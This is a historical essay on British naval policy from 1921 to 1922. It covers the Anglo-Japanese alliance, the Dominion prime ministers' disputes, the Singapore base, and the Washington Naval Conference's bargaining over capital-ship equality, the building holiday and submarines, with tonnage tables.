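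Roger Dingman argued the opposite, that ministers limited battleships because they still valued them. There is a good case for this view. If Lloyd George had been sure that battleships were useless, he could have let the Americans and Japanese waste money on them while Britain built cruisers and aircraft, with no need for a treaty. Bargaining to stop the American ships made sense only if those ships would have given the United States an advantage in war or diplomacy.

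The approval of the four ships is the strongest evidence against Gamble. Ministers agreed to them four months after the inquiry ended, when the case against the battleship was already familiar and the Anti-Waste League was winning seats. They might have done so partly to satisfy the navy's supporters, or to gain something to bargain with. Even so, a government that thought the battleship obsolete would hardly have committed about £38 million to four of them.

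The order of events also fits his argument poorly. Hankey and Grey were looking for a naval agreement with America in the summer of 1919, before the newspaper campaign began. It was also possible to want fewer battleships and still believe in them, as the Admiralty did. In October 1921 it still considered them supreme, but it told the Committee of Imperial Defence that capital ships "run away with the money" and left other parts of the navy short of funds. It thought a substantial reduction would suit British policy.

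A more modest version of Gamble's argument is convincing. Doubt about how long the battleship would remain useful made each new ship a worse investment, even for ministers who did not think it obsolete. The Admiralty estimated that a new ship cost about £9.5 million, or £475,000 a year over the twenty years of service Beatty expected, before interest and running costs. If aircraft or submarines made the ship useless after ten years, the annual cost would be £950,000. A ten-year halt in building would let Britain avoid that risk while the new weapons developed, provided its rivals stopped as well.

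Lloyd George's own doubts seem to have owed a lot to the cost of the ships. He proposed the inquiry a few days after the Finance Committee complained about the services' budgets, and Hankey's diary shows that Lloyd George knew which answer he wanted. The uncertainty about the battleship was real, and it gave him a respectable reason to resist the Admiralty when he already wanted to save money. The July vote suggests that he would have paid for at least some of the ships if there had been no agreement with the Americans.

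## The Dominions and the alliance with Japan

When the Cabinet approved the four ships in July 1921, the Dominion prime ministers were in London for an Imperial Conference. They had spent much of the previous month arguing about whether Britain should renew its alliance with Japan. The alliance spared Britain the cost of a large Pacific fleet, but it also gave Americans a reason to want a navy bigger than Britain's.

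### The alliance and the naval balance

Britain and Japan made their alliance in 1902 and revised it in 1905 and 1911. It committed each to help the other if a third power attacked its territory or interests in Asia. Before 1914 it helped Britain concentrate its fleet against Germany. By 1921 the German fleet had gone, but Britain still could not defend its Far Eastern possessions alone. Gamble describes a 1920 Foreign Office study that found seven points on which British and Japanese interests diverged, including China, trade and the racial policies of the Dominions. A senior official nevertheless concluded that Britain was too weak in the Pacific to do without "a friendly Japan".

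The alliance did not formally oblige Britain to fight the United States. Article IV of the 1911 version released either ally from fighting a country with which it had a treaty of arbitration. Britain negotiated such a treaty with the United States that year, but the Senate refused to ratify it. In September 1914 the two countries agreed to refer disputes to a peace commission, and Britain told Japan that it regarded this agreement as a treaty of arbitration. From then on Britain considered itself free to stay out of a war between Japan and the United States.

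Michael Hall (1990), in *Anglo-American Relations and Naval Policy, 1919*, writes that many Americans still feared the combined naval strength of Britain and Japan in the Pacific. The exemption depended on Britain's reading of a separate treaty. Even if Britain had stayed neutral, Japan could have sent its whole fleet against America without having to guard against the British one.

The alliance therefore made equality with Britain look inadequate to American officers, whose General Board wanted to match the British and Japanese fleets combined while it lasted. On the forecast that gave Britain 30 capital ships and Japan 16 in 1923–24, the United States would have needed 46. If the alliance ended, it would have needed 32, twice Japan's total. With the Admiralty's lower figure for Britain, the requirement would have been 34 ships with the alliance and 32 without it. On either figure, the Americans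 could more easily settle for parity if Britain was no longer Japan's ally.

Michael Fry, in his chapter of Goldstein and Maurer's collection, explains that Britain needed either a strong Pacific fleet or the alliance with Japan, because having neither would leave the Pacific to the Americans. Having both, however, would provoke the United States. A naval agreement that included Japan offered a solution.

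### The Cabinet's plan of May 1921

Curzon brought the question to the Cabinet on 30 May, three weeks before the Imperial Conference. He admitted that the original reasons for the alliance had disappeared and that it offended both Americans and Chinese. But he thought the case for renewal was stronger, because the alliance restrained Japan, saved Britain from keeping large forces in the Far East, and would be useful if Russia or Germany recovered. He recommended renewing it for four or five years, on terms consistent with the League of Nations Covenant.

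Churchill and Lee objected that the alliance was damaging relations with America. Lee wanted a conference on the Pacific, leading to a pact between Britain, Japan and the United States. Churchill said that Canada had suggested making its own arrangement with the Americans if Britain renewed the alliance, and that Australia and New Zealand supported it only out of fear. Most of their colleagues worried more about offending Japan. Chamberlain and Lloyd George thought Japan might join Russia and Germany.

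Ministers combined the two proposals. They would ask the Dominions and India to support asking the American President to call a conference on Pacific affairs. Before that, Britain would assure Japan that it did not intend to drop the alliance. It would renew the treaty for less than ten years, in a form that would not offend Americans, and if necessary extend it for three months at a time during the talks.

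### The prime ministers disagree

The Imperial Conference held 34 full meetings between 20 June and 5 August, according to the official summary in the New Zealand General Assembly's *Conference of Prime Ministers and Representatives of the United Kingdom, the Dominions* (1921). William Hughes of Australia wanted to renew the alliance, provided the new treaty plainly excluded war with the United States. He argued that Britain would have more influence over Japan as an ally than as a potential enemy, and that dropping the treaty would isolate Japan and wound its pride. William Massey of New Zealand also supported renewal and recalled Japan's help during the war.

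Arthur Meighen, who had been prime minister of Canada for less than a year, was cautious in public. A press cable of 9 June, in Papers Past's *Imperial Affairs*, reported that he would support renewing the alliance under certain conditions. But he had privately suggested to Lloyd George in February that a wider pact should replace the alliance and that a Canadian envoy should approach Washington about a conference.

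On 29 June Meighen rejected renewing the alliance in any form. He said it had not stopped Japan from exploiting China and would damage relations with America whatever Britain's intentions. Fry explains that Meighen also believed the alliance gave the Americans an excuse to build warships, and that ending it would open the way to a naval agreement. Hughes reduced this argument to "listen to America". He said that Australia's survival might be at stake and that he would give up the alliance only if the United States guaranteed his country's safety.

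Both men based their arguments on geography. Canada could rely on American protection because the United States would not tolerate an invasion next door. Australia and New Zealand were much closer to Japan and had no such assurance.

Jan Smuts of South Africa looked for a compromise. He thought "a race of armaments against America" would be the worst mistake the Empire could make, and he disliked exclusive alliances. He argued that an agreement between Britain, Japan and America could settle both disarmament and the future of the alliance. The Foreign Office had been considering a similar pact since February 1920, but the US Senate seemed unlikely to approve one. In June 1921 Charles Evans Hughes, the American Secretary of State, suggested that the three governments issue identical statements of policy instead, but the British Cabinet did not consider these an adequate substitute for the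 alliance.

### The Lord Chancellor's ruling and Harding's invitation

The dispute was urgent because Curzon believed the treaty was about to expire. In July 1920 Britain and Japan had jointly informed the League that their alliance was not fully consistent with its Covenant. Curzon treated this as notice to end the alliance and told the conference on 28 June that it would lapse on 13 July. On 30 June, at Lloyd George's suggestion, the Cabinet asked the Lord Chancellor, Lord Birkenhead, to reconsider the question. He ruled that neither country had given notice, so the alliance would continue until a year after one of them did.

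Birkenhead's ruling that the treaty was still in force saved ministers from having to choose at once between Canada and Australia. Lloyd George told the Commons on 11 July that Curzon had also thought it was in force, and The Spectator (1921) repeated this that week. But the minutes Gamble cites show Curzon taking the opposite view shortly before the ruling. Birkenhead may have been right in law, since the Japanese government read the notice as he did, but he gave his opinion just when the Cabinet most needed that answer.

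On 1 July the prime ministers agreed to approach the United States, Japan and China about a conference, and to leave the alliance in force unless one of the allies ended it. Curzon proposed the conference to the American ambassador on 5 July and suggested that it might also end naval competition. Within a week Harding had invited the powers to discuss limiting armaments in Washington, with a meeting on Pacific questions beforehand.

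Britain wanted to settle the Pacific questions first, while the Dominion prime ministers were still available. It proposed talks in London and then offered to send Lloyd George, Curzon, Meighen, Hughes and Massey to Bar Harbor, Maine, in August. The Americans refused, so Britain had to negotiate about ships before the future of its alliance with Japan was settled. Lloyd George predicted that going to Washington would be "a gross waste of time". The formal invitation in August went to Britain alone, but Canada, Australia and New Zealand later sent representatives as part of a British Empire delegation.

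### How much Canada changed

J. Bartlet Brebner, a Canadian-born historian, is associated with the view that Canada brought about the Washington Conference, and he published an article on the subject in 1935. Stewart (2025), in *What North Atlantic Triangle?*, writes that Brebner was dissatisfied with histories that presented Canada as mainly British or mainly North American. Brebner later coined the phrase "North Atlantic triangle" for Canada, Britain and the United States. Stewart thinks Canadian scholars liked the idea because it let their country "punch above its weight" in accounts of the past. Brebner may still have been right about 1921, but he wrote decades before historians could read the Cabinet minutes.

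The minutes show that British ministers decided on 30 May to seek an American conference, a month before Meighen's clash with Hughes. Lee had already appealed publicly for naval talks in March. Meighen had some influence on the May decision, because he had proposed a Pacific conference in February and Churchill used Canada's position in the Cabinet debate. But Hughes, his main opponent, also wanted a conference, and on 21 June he urged Lloyd George to invite the United States, Japan and France to meet and stop building warships. Lloyd George would probably have sought talks even if Canada had supported the alliance.

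Canada had more effect on the alliance itself. In May the Cabinet intended to renew it for several years. Churchill and Lee opposed the alliance, but they were in a minority. On 30 June Curzon warned the Cabinet that Canada might dissociate itself from a renewal, which would have divided the Empire over its relations with the United States. By August, according to the New Zealand General Assembly's summary, the conference was "anxious" to replace the alliance with a larger arrangement with America and Japan.

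But Fry points out that Meighen and Smuts "had not triumphed". On 27 July Lloyd George, under pressure from Hughes, confirmed that a modified alliance would continue if the three powers could not agree. Meighen had helped prevent a simple renewal, but he could not make Britain drop the alliance without a replacement. The alliance ended only with the Four-Power Treaty of December 1921, in which, as 1914-1918-online explains, Britain, the United States, Japan and France promised to respect one another's Pacific possessions.

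American opposition to the alliance probably mattered more than Canada's. Meighen mainly argued that the alliance would offend the United States, and that argument would have had little force if the Americans had not minded.

### The Singapore base

The Admiralty wanted to be able to fight Japan whether or not the alliance continued. In 1919 it had sent Jellicoe to advise the Dominions and India on their navies. He identified Japan as the most likely enemy and recommended keeping eight battleships and eight battlecruisers in the Far East. The Admiralty was then planning to keep only twenty capital ships in full commission, so Jellicoe's fleet would have taken four-fifths of them. The Admiralty rebuked him for giving his plans to the Australian government without permission.

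The Admiralty preferred to keep the main fleet in European waters and send it east in a crisis. This required fuel along the route and a large base at the end. The Admiralty chose Singapore for the base because Hong Kong was too exposed to Japanese attack. In October 1919 it warned that three months might pass before Britain could establish naval superiority in the Far East. By May 1921 its planners thought that, with extra fuel depots, the fleet could sail from the Mediterranean to Singapore in 40 days.

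A committee estimated in June 1921 that the Singapore base would cost £4.9 million over eight years, or roughly £600,000 a year. The total was about half the price of a new battleship. On 10 June a smaller group from the Committee of Imperial Defence agreed that the strategic arguments for the base were irrefutable. But its members feared that the government might fall if the public learned of large spending on a naval base. Balfour proposed that Britain commit itself to developing Singapore but put off most of the expense. The Cabinet agreed on 16 June, on condition that it would spend no large sums for two years.

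The emphasis on Japan was partly tactical. In May the same group had discussed Bermuda as a base against the American navy, but decided to mention it as little as possible because planning for war with America would offend Canadians. It agreed to steer the Imperial Conference towards the Pacific instead. Beatty had already reviewed a staff paper on such a war in January, in which a British fleet at Bermuda and Halifax would attack the American navy while it was divided between two oceans.

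The Singapore plan did little for the Dominions' immediate safety. Balfour told the prime ministers on 28 June that the Empire would be vulnerable in the Pacific until the base was ready, and should stay on good terms with Japan. Fry adds that nobody knew how quickly Britain could build the base, or whether the fleet could leave Europe if a rival appeared there. Accepting parity would make these doubts more serious, because a fleet no larger than America's would have to protect both Europe and the Pacific.

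### Who would pay for the navy?

Britain and the colonies had argued over naval costs since at least 1887, when the Australian colonies agreed to pay £126,000 a year towards a squadron in their waters. The Admiralty wanted a single fleet it could send anywhere, while the colonies wanted ships that would stay nearby. In 1909 the Admiralty accepted offers from Australia and New Zealand to pay for new capital ships, and agreed to station modern ships in Dominion waters. Churchill broke that agreement in 1914, which annoyed both Dominions. Canada's Senate blocked a plan to give Britain three battleships. In 1918 the Dominions rejected an Admiralty scheme for one imperial navy under central control.

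In July 1921 the Admiralty asked the Dominions for help with fuel stores, oil reserves and Pacific bases, which cost less than battleships and were directly useful to the Dominions in the Pacific. Lee told the conference there was "very grave doubt" that Britain could afford even the one-power standard unless the whole Empire helped, and he compared what Britain and the Dominions spent per head on naval defence. Beatty explained that the fleet could reach the Far East only if it had oil on the way and a base at Singapore.

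The prime ministers discussed contributions on 19 July. Hughes proposed that the Dominions divide their share according to their white populations. He had said in June that they should pay less per head than Britain, which also had colonies and India to defend, and that they should spend the money on their own navies. Massey agreed to a proportional share. Meighen refused, because Canada was not under threat and its voters saw no reason to pay for imperial defence. The Canadian House of Commons had also instructed him to accept no commitments. Smuts also objected, although counting only white inhabitants would have greatly reduced South Africa's share. Hughes and Massey then withdrew their offers.

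At the conference, the Dominions agreed that equality with any other naval power, including the United States, was "a minimum standard" for the Empire's security. They did not agree to pay for such a fleet, because the conference left the method and cost to each parliament and deferred recommendations until after the disarmament conference.

Gamble concludes that the positions Meighen and Hughes took ruled out Dominion contributions to a building programme, but his own account contains an exception. On 20 July the prime ministers divided about £16.4 million of German reparations among the parts of the Empire, and then, despite Meighen's opposition, adopted Smuts's suggestion to put reparations towards the new battleships. The share for the Dominions, India and the colonies was about £2.2 million. Even if all of that share had gone to the ships, it would have made little difference to Britain's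 burden, since it was only 6 per cent of the £38 million needed for four ships.

The Cabinet still approved the four ships the day after Meighen's refusal. His refusal mattered more to the prospect of a long naval race with America, in which British taxpayers would have had to pay for later battleships as well as the oil stores and the Singapore base.

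## The bargaining at Washington

The Dominions would not share the cost of a long naval race, so Britain's cheapest way to stay level with the United States was to persuade the Americans to stop building. The delegation that sailed in the first week of November 1921 was ready to accept almost any plan that achieved this, provided Britain kept the right of blockade and could still build its base at Singapore.

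### What Britain wanted

In early October the Admiralty had proposed limiting the number of capital ships, with Britain and the United States each keeping three for every two Japan kept. Only post-Jutland ships would count, and navies would replace them after twenty years. The Admiralty also favoured abolishing submarines. It thought Britain would find even "absolute equality" with the American fleet hard to achieve. Rear-Admiral Chatfield, who drafted much of the plan, wanted to limit ships by number because a government could falsify a ship's tonnage but could hardly hide the ship.

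The Committee of Imperial Defence accepted most of this. On 24 October it defined the aim as the largest cut in spending compatible with the Empire's vital interests, and advised the delegation to let other countries make the first proposals. Churchill suggested that, as a bargaining device, Britain announce four battleships in addition to those approved in July and then offer to cancel them. The Cabinet left the use of this "paper programme" to the chief delegate.

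Balfour led the British delegation because Lloyd George had to stay in London for the Irish negotiations and never managed to join him. Balfour was 73 and had suggested that Bonar Law go instead, but he suited the task. He had supported a strong navy throughout his career and had written in 1917 that he would like nothing better than a defensive alliance with America. The Cabinet gave him no detailed mandate. He expected to settle the future of the Japanese alliance before discussing ships, and on 11 November he showed a draft treaty to Charles Evans Hughes, the American Secretary of State, who would not discuss what he planned to say the next day.

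### Hughes's proposal

Hughes opened the conference on 12 November with a complete plan that only eleven men had known about in advance. He argued that one building programme always led to another and that the only way out was "to end it now". The three largest naval powers would abandon all the capital ships they were building or planning, scrap many older ones, and start no more for at least ten years. Each fleet's existing strength would determine its maximum size. Harding and Hughes (1921), *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, the official print of the opening speeches, lists the ships by name.

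| | New ships to give up | Older ships to scrap | Total | Ships to keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 15 (618,000 tons) | 15 (227,740 tons) | 30 (845,740 tons) | 18 |
| Britain | 4 (172,000 tons) | 19 (411,375 tons) | 23 (583,375 tons) | 22 |
| Japan | 7 (289,100 tons) | 10 (159,828 tons) | 17 (448,928 tons) | 10 |

The Spectator (1921) gave the total as 66 ships, a common figure that leaves out the four new British ones. These were the improved *Hoods* that the Cabinet had approved in July, and Britain had not yet begun building them. Britain had already scrapped some of the nineteen older ships. Japan was to drop another eight ships that it had not begun. The United States was therefore offering by far the largest sacrifice of new ships, on which it had already spent more than $330 million.

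In return the United States would get equality with Britain, because Hughes counted work already done on unfinished ships as part of a navy's existing strength. Sir John Salmond's report as New Zealand's delegate, *Conference on the Limitation of Armaments* (1922), gives the tonnage of the ships each navy kept. Adding the older ships on Hughes's scrapping list produces rough totals of 728,000 tons of completed American ships and 992,000 tons of British ones. On completed ships alone, the American fleet was less than three-quarters the size of the British. Counting half the tonnage of the fifteen unfinished ships makes it slightly larger.

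Japan objected to counting work on unfinished ships because such ships could not fight. According to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum by the Secretary of State of a Conversation with Ambassador Jusserand* (1921), Hughes replied that the work was "manifestly a part of her naval strength". Britain could have made the same objection, and would have gained more from it than Japan, but the Americans could then have finished their ships. Churchill's paper programme did not help Britain either, since Hughes gave credit only for work already done.

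### Why Balfour accepted equality so quickly

Balfour made notes on the backs of envelopes during the speech and worked out his reply over lunch with Hankey. He would accept the plan in principle and raise reservations about submarines, smaller warships and the replacement of old battleships. The naval staff reached nearly the same position the next day. They agreed completely with the lists of ships to keep and scrap, and accepted the ratio of 5:5:3 for Britain, America and Japan, subject to revision if Germany or Russia rebuilt its navy.

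On 15 November Balfour told the conference that the proportions were acceptable and the limits on size reasonable. The Spectator reported that he contrasted an "impregnable, solid, self-sufficient" America with an empire that depended entirely on its sea communications. He was preparing to argue for a larger British allowance of cruisers. He also pointed out that Hughes had left out France and Italy, whose navies were much closer to Britain.

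Equality caused little trouble because Britain had already accepted it in the one-power standard. Hughes's terms were also better than British planners had expected. Britain would begin with 22 capital ships to America's 18, and the two fleets would become equal only as new ships replaced old ones. Britain would also have five ships for every three of Japan's, a wider margin than the three to two the Admiralty had proposed.

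Above all, the plan removed the ships the Admiralty had been warning about since 1919. When the Cabinet later urged Balfour to challenge the size of the French army, he answered that the important thing was to counter America's post-Jutland programme. He thought it unwise to risk a probable naval agreement for an unlikely one on land forces.

### The quarrel over the building holiday

The ten-year building holiday caused much more trouble, mostly among the British themselves. Beatty wrote that Britain had already had a five-year holiday, which had almost ruined its armament firms. He argued that keeping them in business for another ten years would require large subsidies, which would wipe out the savings on battleships. He also expected "a hectic period of feverish building" when the holiday ended.

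That fear came from the details of Hughes's plan. A navy could start replacing a ship once it was seventeen years old, but not until ten years after the agreement. Most of the British fleet had been built just before or during the war, so a large part of it would be due for replacement soon after the ten-year building holiday ended. Britain would have to start fourteen ships between 1932 and 1934, and Beatty told the delegation that the country could not build fourteen at once even in 1921. Balfour calculated that the three powers together would have to begin 27 ships within two years.

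Beatty and Chatfield wanted slow, continuous replacement instead. After consulting the main armament firms, the Admiralty recommended two new ships every three years. The admirals argued that this would cost less over the life of the fleet, keep skilled men employed and let battleship design keep up with submarines and aircraft. They also thought it would make war less likely, because a country that kept two building docks in constant use would alarm its neighbours less than one that suddenly filled six.

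The delegation supported them, but Lloyd George did not. On 15 November he telegraphed that the "sovereign virtue" of the holiday was a complete halt in capital-ship building for ten years. The Admiralty had often said that post-Jutland ships made older ones obsolete, and he used this argument against it. If nobody built better ships, existing fleets would keep their value. He preferred subsidising the factories to building battleships, and said he would "regret our country taking the lead" in asking for steady replacement.

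Balfour answered two days later that future governments might not keep paying subsidies, and that other countries might nationalise their naval factories and so keep them ready. If there had to be a holiday, he wanted it to cover all warships, so that the Americans and Japanese could not use it to build up their smaller craft. On 30 November the Admiralty estimated that reviving the armour industry after a long gap would cost about £30 million, and that subsidies for shipyards, armour and gun mountings would cost £5–6 million a year.

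Ministers were unmoved. At the start of December they told Balfour that within ten years "the march of science" might make it impossible to build a battleship that could survive attack, and that Britain need not replace its ships as fast as the plan allowed. The second point was a good answer to the Admiralty's figures, which were based on every replacement beginning as soon as the rules permitted.

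The dispute became bitter on 10 December, when a telegram in Curzon's name told Balfour to accept the holiday "definitely". Stephen Roskill attributes the draft to Churchill. American newspapers had reported that British naval experts were showing their American counterparts why the scheme would not work, and the telegram suggested that admirals on both sides were conspiring to frustrate their governments. Beatty, by then back in London, recorded his "utmost amazement" and denied the charge. Balfour replied that he had approved the discussions himself and that the American Secretary of the Navy had noticed the scheme's faults within two days of Hughes's speech.

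Beatty argued against the holiday again on 17 December. He estimated that it would cost £20 million more than gradual replacement, plus another £20 million in unemployment pay. The Cabinet seems to have ignored him. Even if his figures were right, much of the extra cost would fall in the 1930s, and the Treasury had told ministers that they would have to make immediate cuts or raise taxes to balance the budget.

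The final treaty gave each side part of what it wanted. The admirals failed to prevent the building holiday, but they got steady replacement after it. Britain could build two capital ships immediately but could start no others until 1931. After that, according to Salmond, it could begin one or two a year until 1939. This meant five new ships in 1932–34 instead of fourteen.

### The *Mutsu* and two new British battleships

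The two immediate ships resulted from a dispute between Japan and the United States. Baron Tomosaburo Kato, the Japanese navy minister and chief delegate, wanted Japan to have 70 per cent of British or American strength instead of the 60 per cent the Americans had offered. Hughes replied that, by his experts' calculations, Japan deserved only 50. After the naval officers examined the figures together, the Americans raised their estimate of Japan's existing strength to about 58 per cent of their own but would not go above their original offer. Balfour supported Hughes.

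On 1 December Kato told Balfour that he personally favoured an agreement but needed something to show the Japanese public. He could accept 60 per cent if the Americans promised not to strengthen their Pacific fortifications. He also wanted to keep the battleship *Mutsu*, which Hughes had listed as unfinished. The Japanese said that it was complete, and schoolchildren had helped to pay for it with their savings. Balfour warned Kato that if the conference failed, the United States would probably build on a large scale and leave Japan worse off.

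He then took Kato's terms to Hughes. The Americans agreed to leave Guam and the Philippines as they were, but not Hawaii, which was more than 3,000 miles from Japan. Hughes made his agreement conditional on the 60 per cent ratio and the Four-Power Treaty. When a Japanese officer asked about the British bases, Chatfield answered that Britain would probably leave Hong Kong as it was but would not give up its plans for Singapore. The Japanese did not press the point, and Britain kept Singapore, the base it cared about most.

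The *Mutsu* was harder to deal with because so few of the newest ships would survive. Under Hughes's original plan, each of the three navies would have had one. Letting Japan keep a second would have put it ahead of both Britain and America in the most powerful type. The three governments therefore agreed on an exchange:

| | New ships allowed | Older ships to scrap in return | Newest ships, original plan | Newest ships, after the exchange |
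|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | *Mutsu* kept | *Settsu* | 1 | 2 |
| United States | Two completed | *North Dakota*, *Delaware* | 1 | 3 |
| Britain | Two built | *King George V*, *Ajax*, *Centurion*, *Thunderer* | 1 | 3 |

In the newest ships, this was the three-to-two margin over Japan that the Admiralty had asked for in October.

Balfour next tried to get larger ships. The Admiralty wanted ships of about 45,000 tons, and said that a well-protected ship of 35,000 tons, the limit in Hughes's plan, could not carry the 16-inch guns it had intended. On 13 December Balfour asked for two ships of the larger design and offered to scrap more old ships in exchange. Navy General Board notes that Kato agreed without instructions from Tokyo, and takes this as a sign that Japan wanted the *Mutsu* because of the American fleet, not the British one. Hughes refused because the larger ships would upset the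 balance of tonnage between Britain and the United States.

Chatfield then found a smaller advantage in how the two navies measured a ship's displacement, since the Americans included fuel and water and the British did not. Hughes accepted the British method on 15 December, which made a 35,000-ton ship about 2,000 tons heavier by American reckoning. Article II of the treaty allows two ships of up to 35,000 tons "standard displacement" each, according to the official text from Britain's foreign ministry, the FCDO (1924).

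Supporters of disarmament were disappointed. The League of Nations Union's *The Month in Perspective* regretted that Japan's refusal to part with the *Mutsu* would make the scrapping less drastic. Lloyd George's government, however, welcomed the exchange. Ministers thought Britain would gain more relative strength from it than the other two, and the work would reduce unemployment on the Clyde and the Tyne. Although they had doubts about the battleship and insisted on the building holiday in the same instructions, they wanted two new battleships when the terms were good.

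### Submarines, cruisers and the French

The agreement still depended on France and Italy. Italy wanted only to equal France. On 15 December the French admiral Ferdinand de Bon asked for 350,000 tons of capital ships, twice what Hughes had offered. Hughes appealed directly to Aristide Briand, the French premier, who accepted 175,000 tons but refused to apply the same proportion to cruisers, destroyers and submarines.

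These smaller ships worried the British Cabinet more than French battleships did. In November Lloyd George had warned that French submarines could close the English Channel and the Mediterranean to British trade. He was even willing to let France and Italy have more capital ships if they gave up submarines.

On 22 December, Lee proposed for Britain the "total and final abolition" of submarines. He said that they had achieved little against warships but had once reduced Britain to seven weeks' supply of food. Britain would scrap its own submarines, about 80,500 tons, if the others did the same. According to Salmond, the delegation also argued that Britain had needed at least 3,000 vessels to deal with German submarines, even though on average only nine or ten had operated near the British coast at any one time.

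No other country agreed. The French argued that submarines were a legitimate weapon and necessary for their defence, and Hughes's own advisers thought that a weak country with a long coast needed them. De Bon then damaged the French case by remarking that the submarine had proved especially efficient against merchant shipping. Balfour seized on this as evidence that the French wanted submarines to attack merchant ships.

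Hughes suggested limiting submarines instead. His original plan would have let Britain and America increase their submarines to 90,000 tons each, but he now proposed 60,000 tons each and roughly the existing tonnage for everyone else. Balfour accepted at once. Japan rejected its share, and on 28 December France demanded 90,000 tons, about three times what it had. Balfour asked why France's 175,000 tons of battleships needed 90,000 tons of submarines to scout for them. He announced that Britain would build whatever smaller craft it thought necessary to meet the danger.

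This ended any chance of limiting the number of cruisers, which suited Britain well. Hughes had proposed a limit of 450,000 tons each for Britain and the United States, covering cruisers and destroyers together. By the naval staff's count, Britain already had 322,000 tons of smaller warships for the battle fleet and 180,000 for protecting trade, a total of 502,000. Hughes's limit would have forced the navy to shrink as its ships wore out. The Committee of Imperial Defence had insisted in November that the length of Britain's trade routes should determine the number of its cruisers, whatever other countries had.

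Without the French demand, Britain would have had to defend this claim against the Americans, who might well have wanted equality in cruisers too. Instead, the conference limited only the size and guns of each cruiser, to 10,000 tons and 8 inches. Lee supported the limit because otherwise a country could build "capital ships in disguise". He also argued successfully for more aircraft carriers, and the British allowance rose from 80,000 tons to 135,000.

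The British were probably sincere about abolishing submarines, but the admirals, who had never expected the proposal to succeed, were less alarmed than the ministers when it failed. One naval planner pointed out that Britain was about five years ahead of France and Italy in submarines, and experiments with underwater detection by sound were going well.

Elihu Root, a former American Secretary of State, persuaded the five powers to accept rules for submarines in a separate treaty. A submarine had to stop and search a merchant ship before seizing it, and could not sink it until the crew and passengers were safe. Anyone who broke the rules could be tried as a pirate. Chatfield complained that an officer might have to choose between "being shot by his own country for disobedience" and being shot by the enemy for obeying. The treaty never gave Britain the protection Root intended. The U.S. Naval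 Institute's *Submarines and Disarmament Conferences* describes it as still in "suspended animation" in January 1927 because France had not ratified it.

### The treaty and its British critics

The five powers signed the naval treaty on 6 February 1922. Hughes had told the conference a few days earlier that the treaty ended competition in naval armaments, but he said little about its lack of any limit on the number of cruisers, destroyers and submarines.

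Equality itself does not seem to have been the main grievance in Britain. In May, three months after Britain had given up its lead, even a naval critic was asking for fewer battleships. Carlyon Bellairs, a former naval officer who had attacked the Admiralty over Jutland, asked in the Commons whether Britain really had to start its two new battleships that year merely because Japan had kept one ship, and whether it could postpone them, since the first year's spending came to only £127,040 each. Hansard (1922) records Austen Chamberlain's reply that the government had "no alternative" if it was to maintain the agreed ratios. The treaty permitted the ships but did not require them, so Chamberlain was presenting a choice as an obligation.

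Salmond regretted the loss of the battlecruiser *New Zealand*, which his country had paid for and which Britain now had to scrap along with the *Australia*. More seriously, he objected that the treaty restricted battleships but left aircraft, the most dangerous threat to them, free to develop. D'Eyncourt, the navy's chief designer, was more cheerful and compared the new limits to the rules for racing yachts, under which "the best designer will produce the best ship".

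Balfour told Lloyd George that the safeguards of Britain's naval position had been "fully secured" in all essentials, and at no other country's expense. He was judging his own work, but he had met most of his instructions of October 1921. Britain had kept the right of blockade, its plans for Singapore and its freedom to build any number of cruisers. Of their fifteen unfinished capital ships, the Americans were to complete only two as battleships and could convert two more into aircraft carriers. Britain had failed to get submarines abolished. It could build as many small ships as it liked to fight them, but the Geddes committee's proposed cuts had already put the money in doubt.

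## What equality meant in ships and tons, and whether it held

The treaty entitled Britain and the United States to equal battle fleets, but it did not make their fleets equal in 1922. The official text, His Majesty's Stationery Office's *Treaty Between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (1924), lists every capital ship each navy could keep and the years in which new ships would replace old ones. The table shows how the three largest fleets would change under that schedule. The 1936 tonnages are sums from the treaty's lists.

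| Stage | Britain | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ships kept at once | 22 ships, 580,450 tons | 18 ships, 500,650 tons | 10 ships, 301,320 tons |
| After the agreed new ships | 20 ships, 558,950 tons | 18 ships, 525,850 tons | 10 ships, 301,320 tons |
| End of 1936, as planned | 15 ships, 469,700 tons | 15 ships, 496,200 tons | 9 ships, 296,320 tons |
| 1942, as planned | 15 ships, 525,000 tons | 15 ships, 525,000 tons | 9 ships, 315,000 tons |

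Britain began with four more ships than the United States and 16 per cent more tonnage, a difference of 79,800 tons. Histories of the treaty give other totals for the British fleet. Gamble puts it at 658,450 tons, but the ships on the treaty's list add up to 580,450. Hall's figure of 604,000 tons comes from Hughes's opening proposal.

The new ships would narrow the gap. Britain's two new battleships, of up to 35,000 tons each, would replace four old ones totalling 91,500 tons, shrinking its fleet by 21,500 tons. The United States would replace 40,000 tons with 65,200, a gain of 25,200. Britain would then lead by two ships and 33,100 tons, or about 6 per cent.

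Both navies could start replacing their other ships in 1931. They would reach equal numbers in 1935, with sixteen each, and drop to fifteen in 1936. The United States would then be ahead by 26,500 tons, because its surviving older battleships were larger. The two fleets would not match exactly until 1942, when each would have fifteen 35,000-ton ships. Any of the five powers could end the treaty on 31 December 1936 by giving two years' notice, so the agreement could lapse six years before the fleets became exactly equal.

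These tonnages are not strictly comparable, because completed ships kept the ratings their own navies had given them, and the Americans counted fuel and water that the British left out. The British lead in 1922 was therefore somewhat larger than the table shows, and part of the American lead planned for 1936 would have come only from this difference in measurement.

Tonnage was also a poor guide to fighting power. Hall considers the two fleets about equal from the start because the American ships were newer. That seems fair for design and armour but less so for guns. Thirteen of the British ships carried 15-inch guns, while only one of the American ships initially kept had guns larger than 14 inches.

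The treaty ruled out Hankey's 1919 idea that Britain could lay up surplus ships and bring them back later. It took effect on 17 August 1923. Within six months of that date, each navy had to strip the ships on its scrapping list of their guns, ammunition and aiming equipment, and within eighteen months it had to sink them, break them up or turn them into targets. Britain could then regain its old lead only by building new ships, which the treaty also forbade.

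### What the treaty limited and what it left free

Equality applied to two types of ship. For most other parts of naval power, the treaty either limited the size of individual ships or set no limit.

| Subject | Terms for Britain and the United States |
|---|---|
| Capital ships | 525,000 tons each in total; no new ship above 35,000 tons or with guns above 16 inches |
| Aircraft carriers | 135,000 tons each in total; normally no more than 27,000 tons a ship, with guns of up to 8 inches |
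| Cruisers | No more than 10,000 tons a ship, with guns of up to 8 inches on new ships; no limit on numbers |
| Destroyers and submarines | No limit on numbers |
| Merchant ships | No limit on numbers or size |
| Naval bases | No new bases or fortifications in part of the Pacific; no limit elsewhere |

Even in carriers, equality meant only that both navies had the same upper limit. The treaty classed all existing carriers as experimental, so either navy could replace them at once, but neither had to build up to its allowance.

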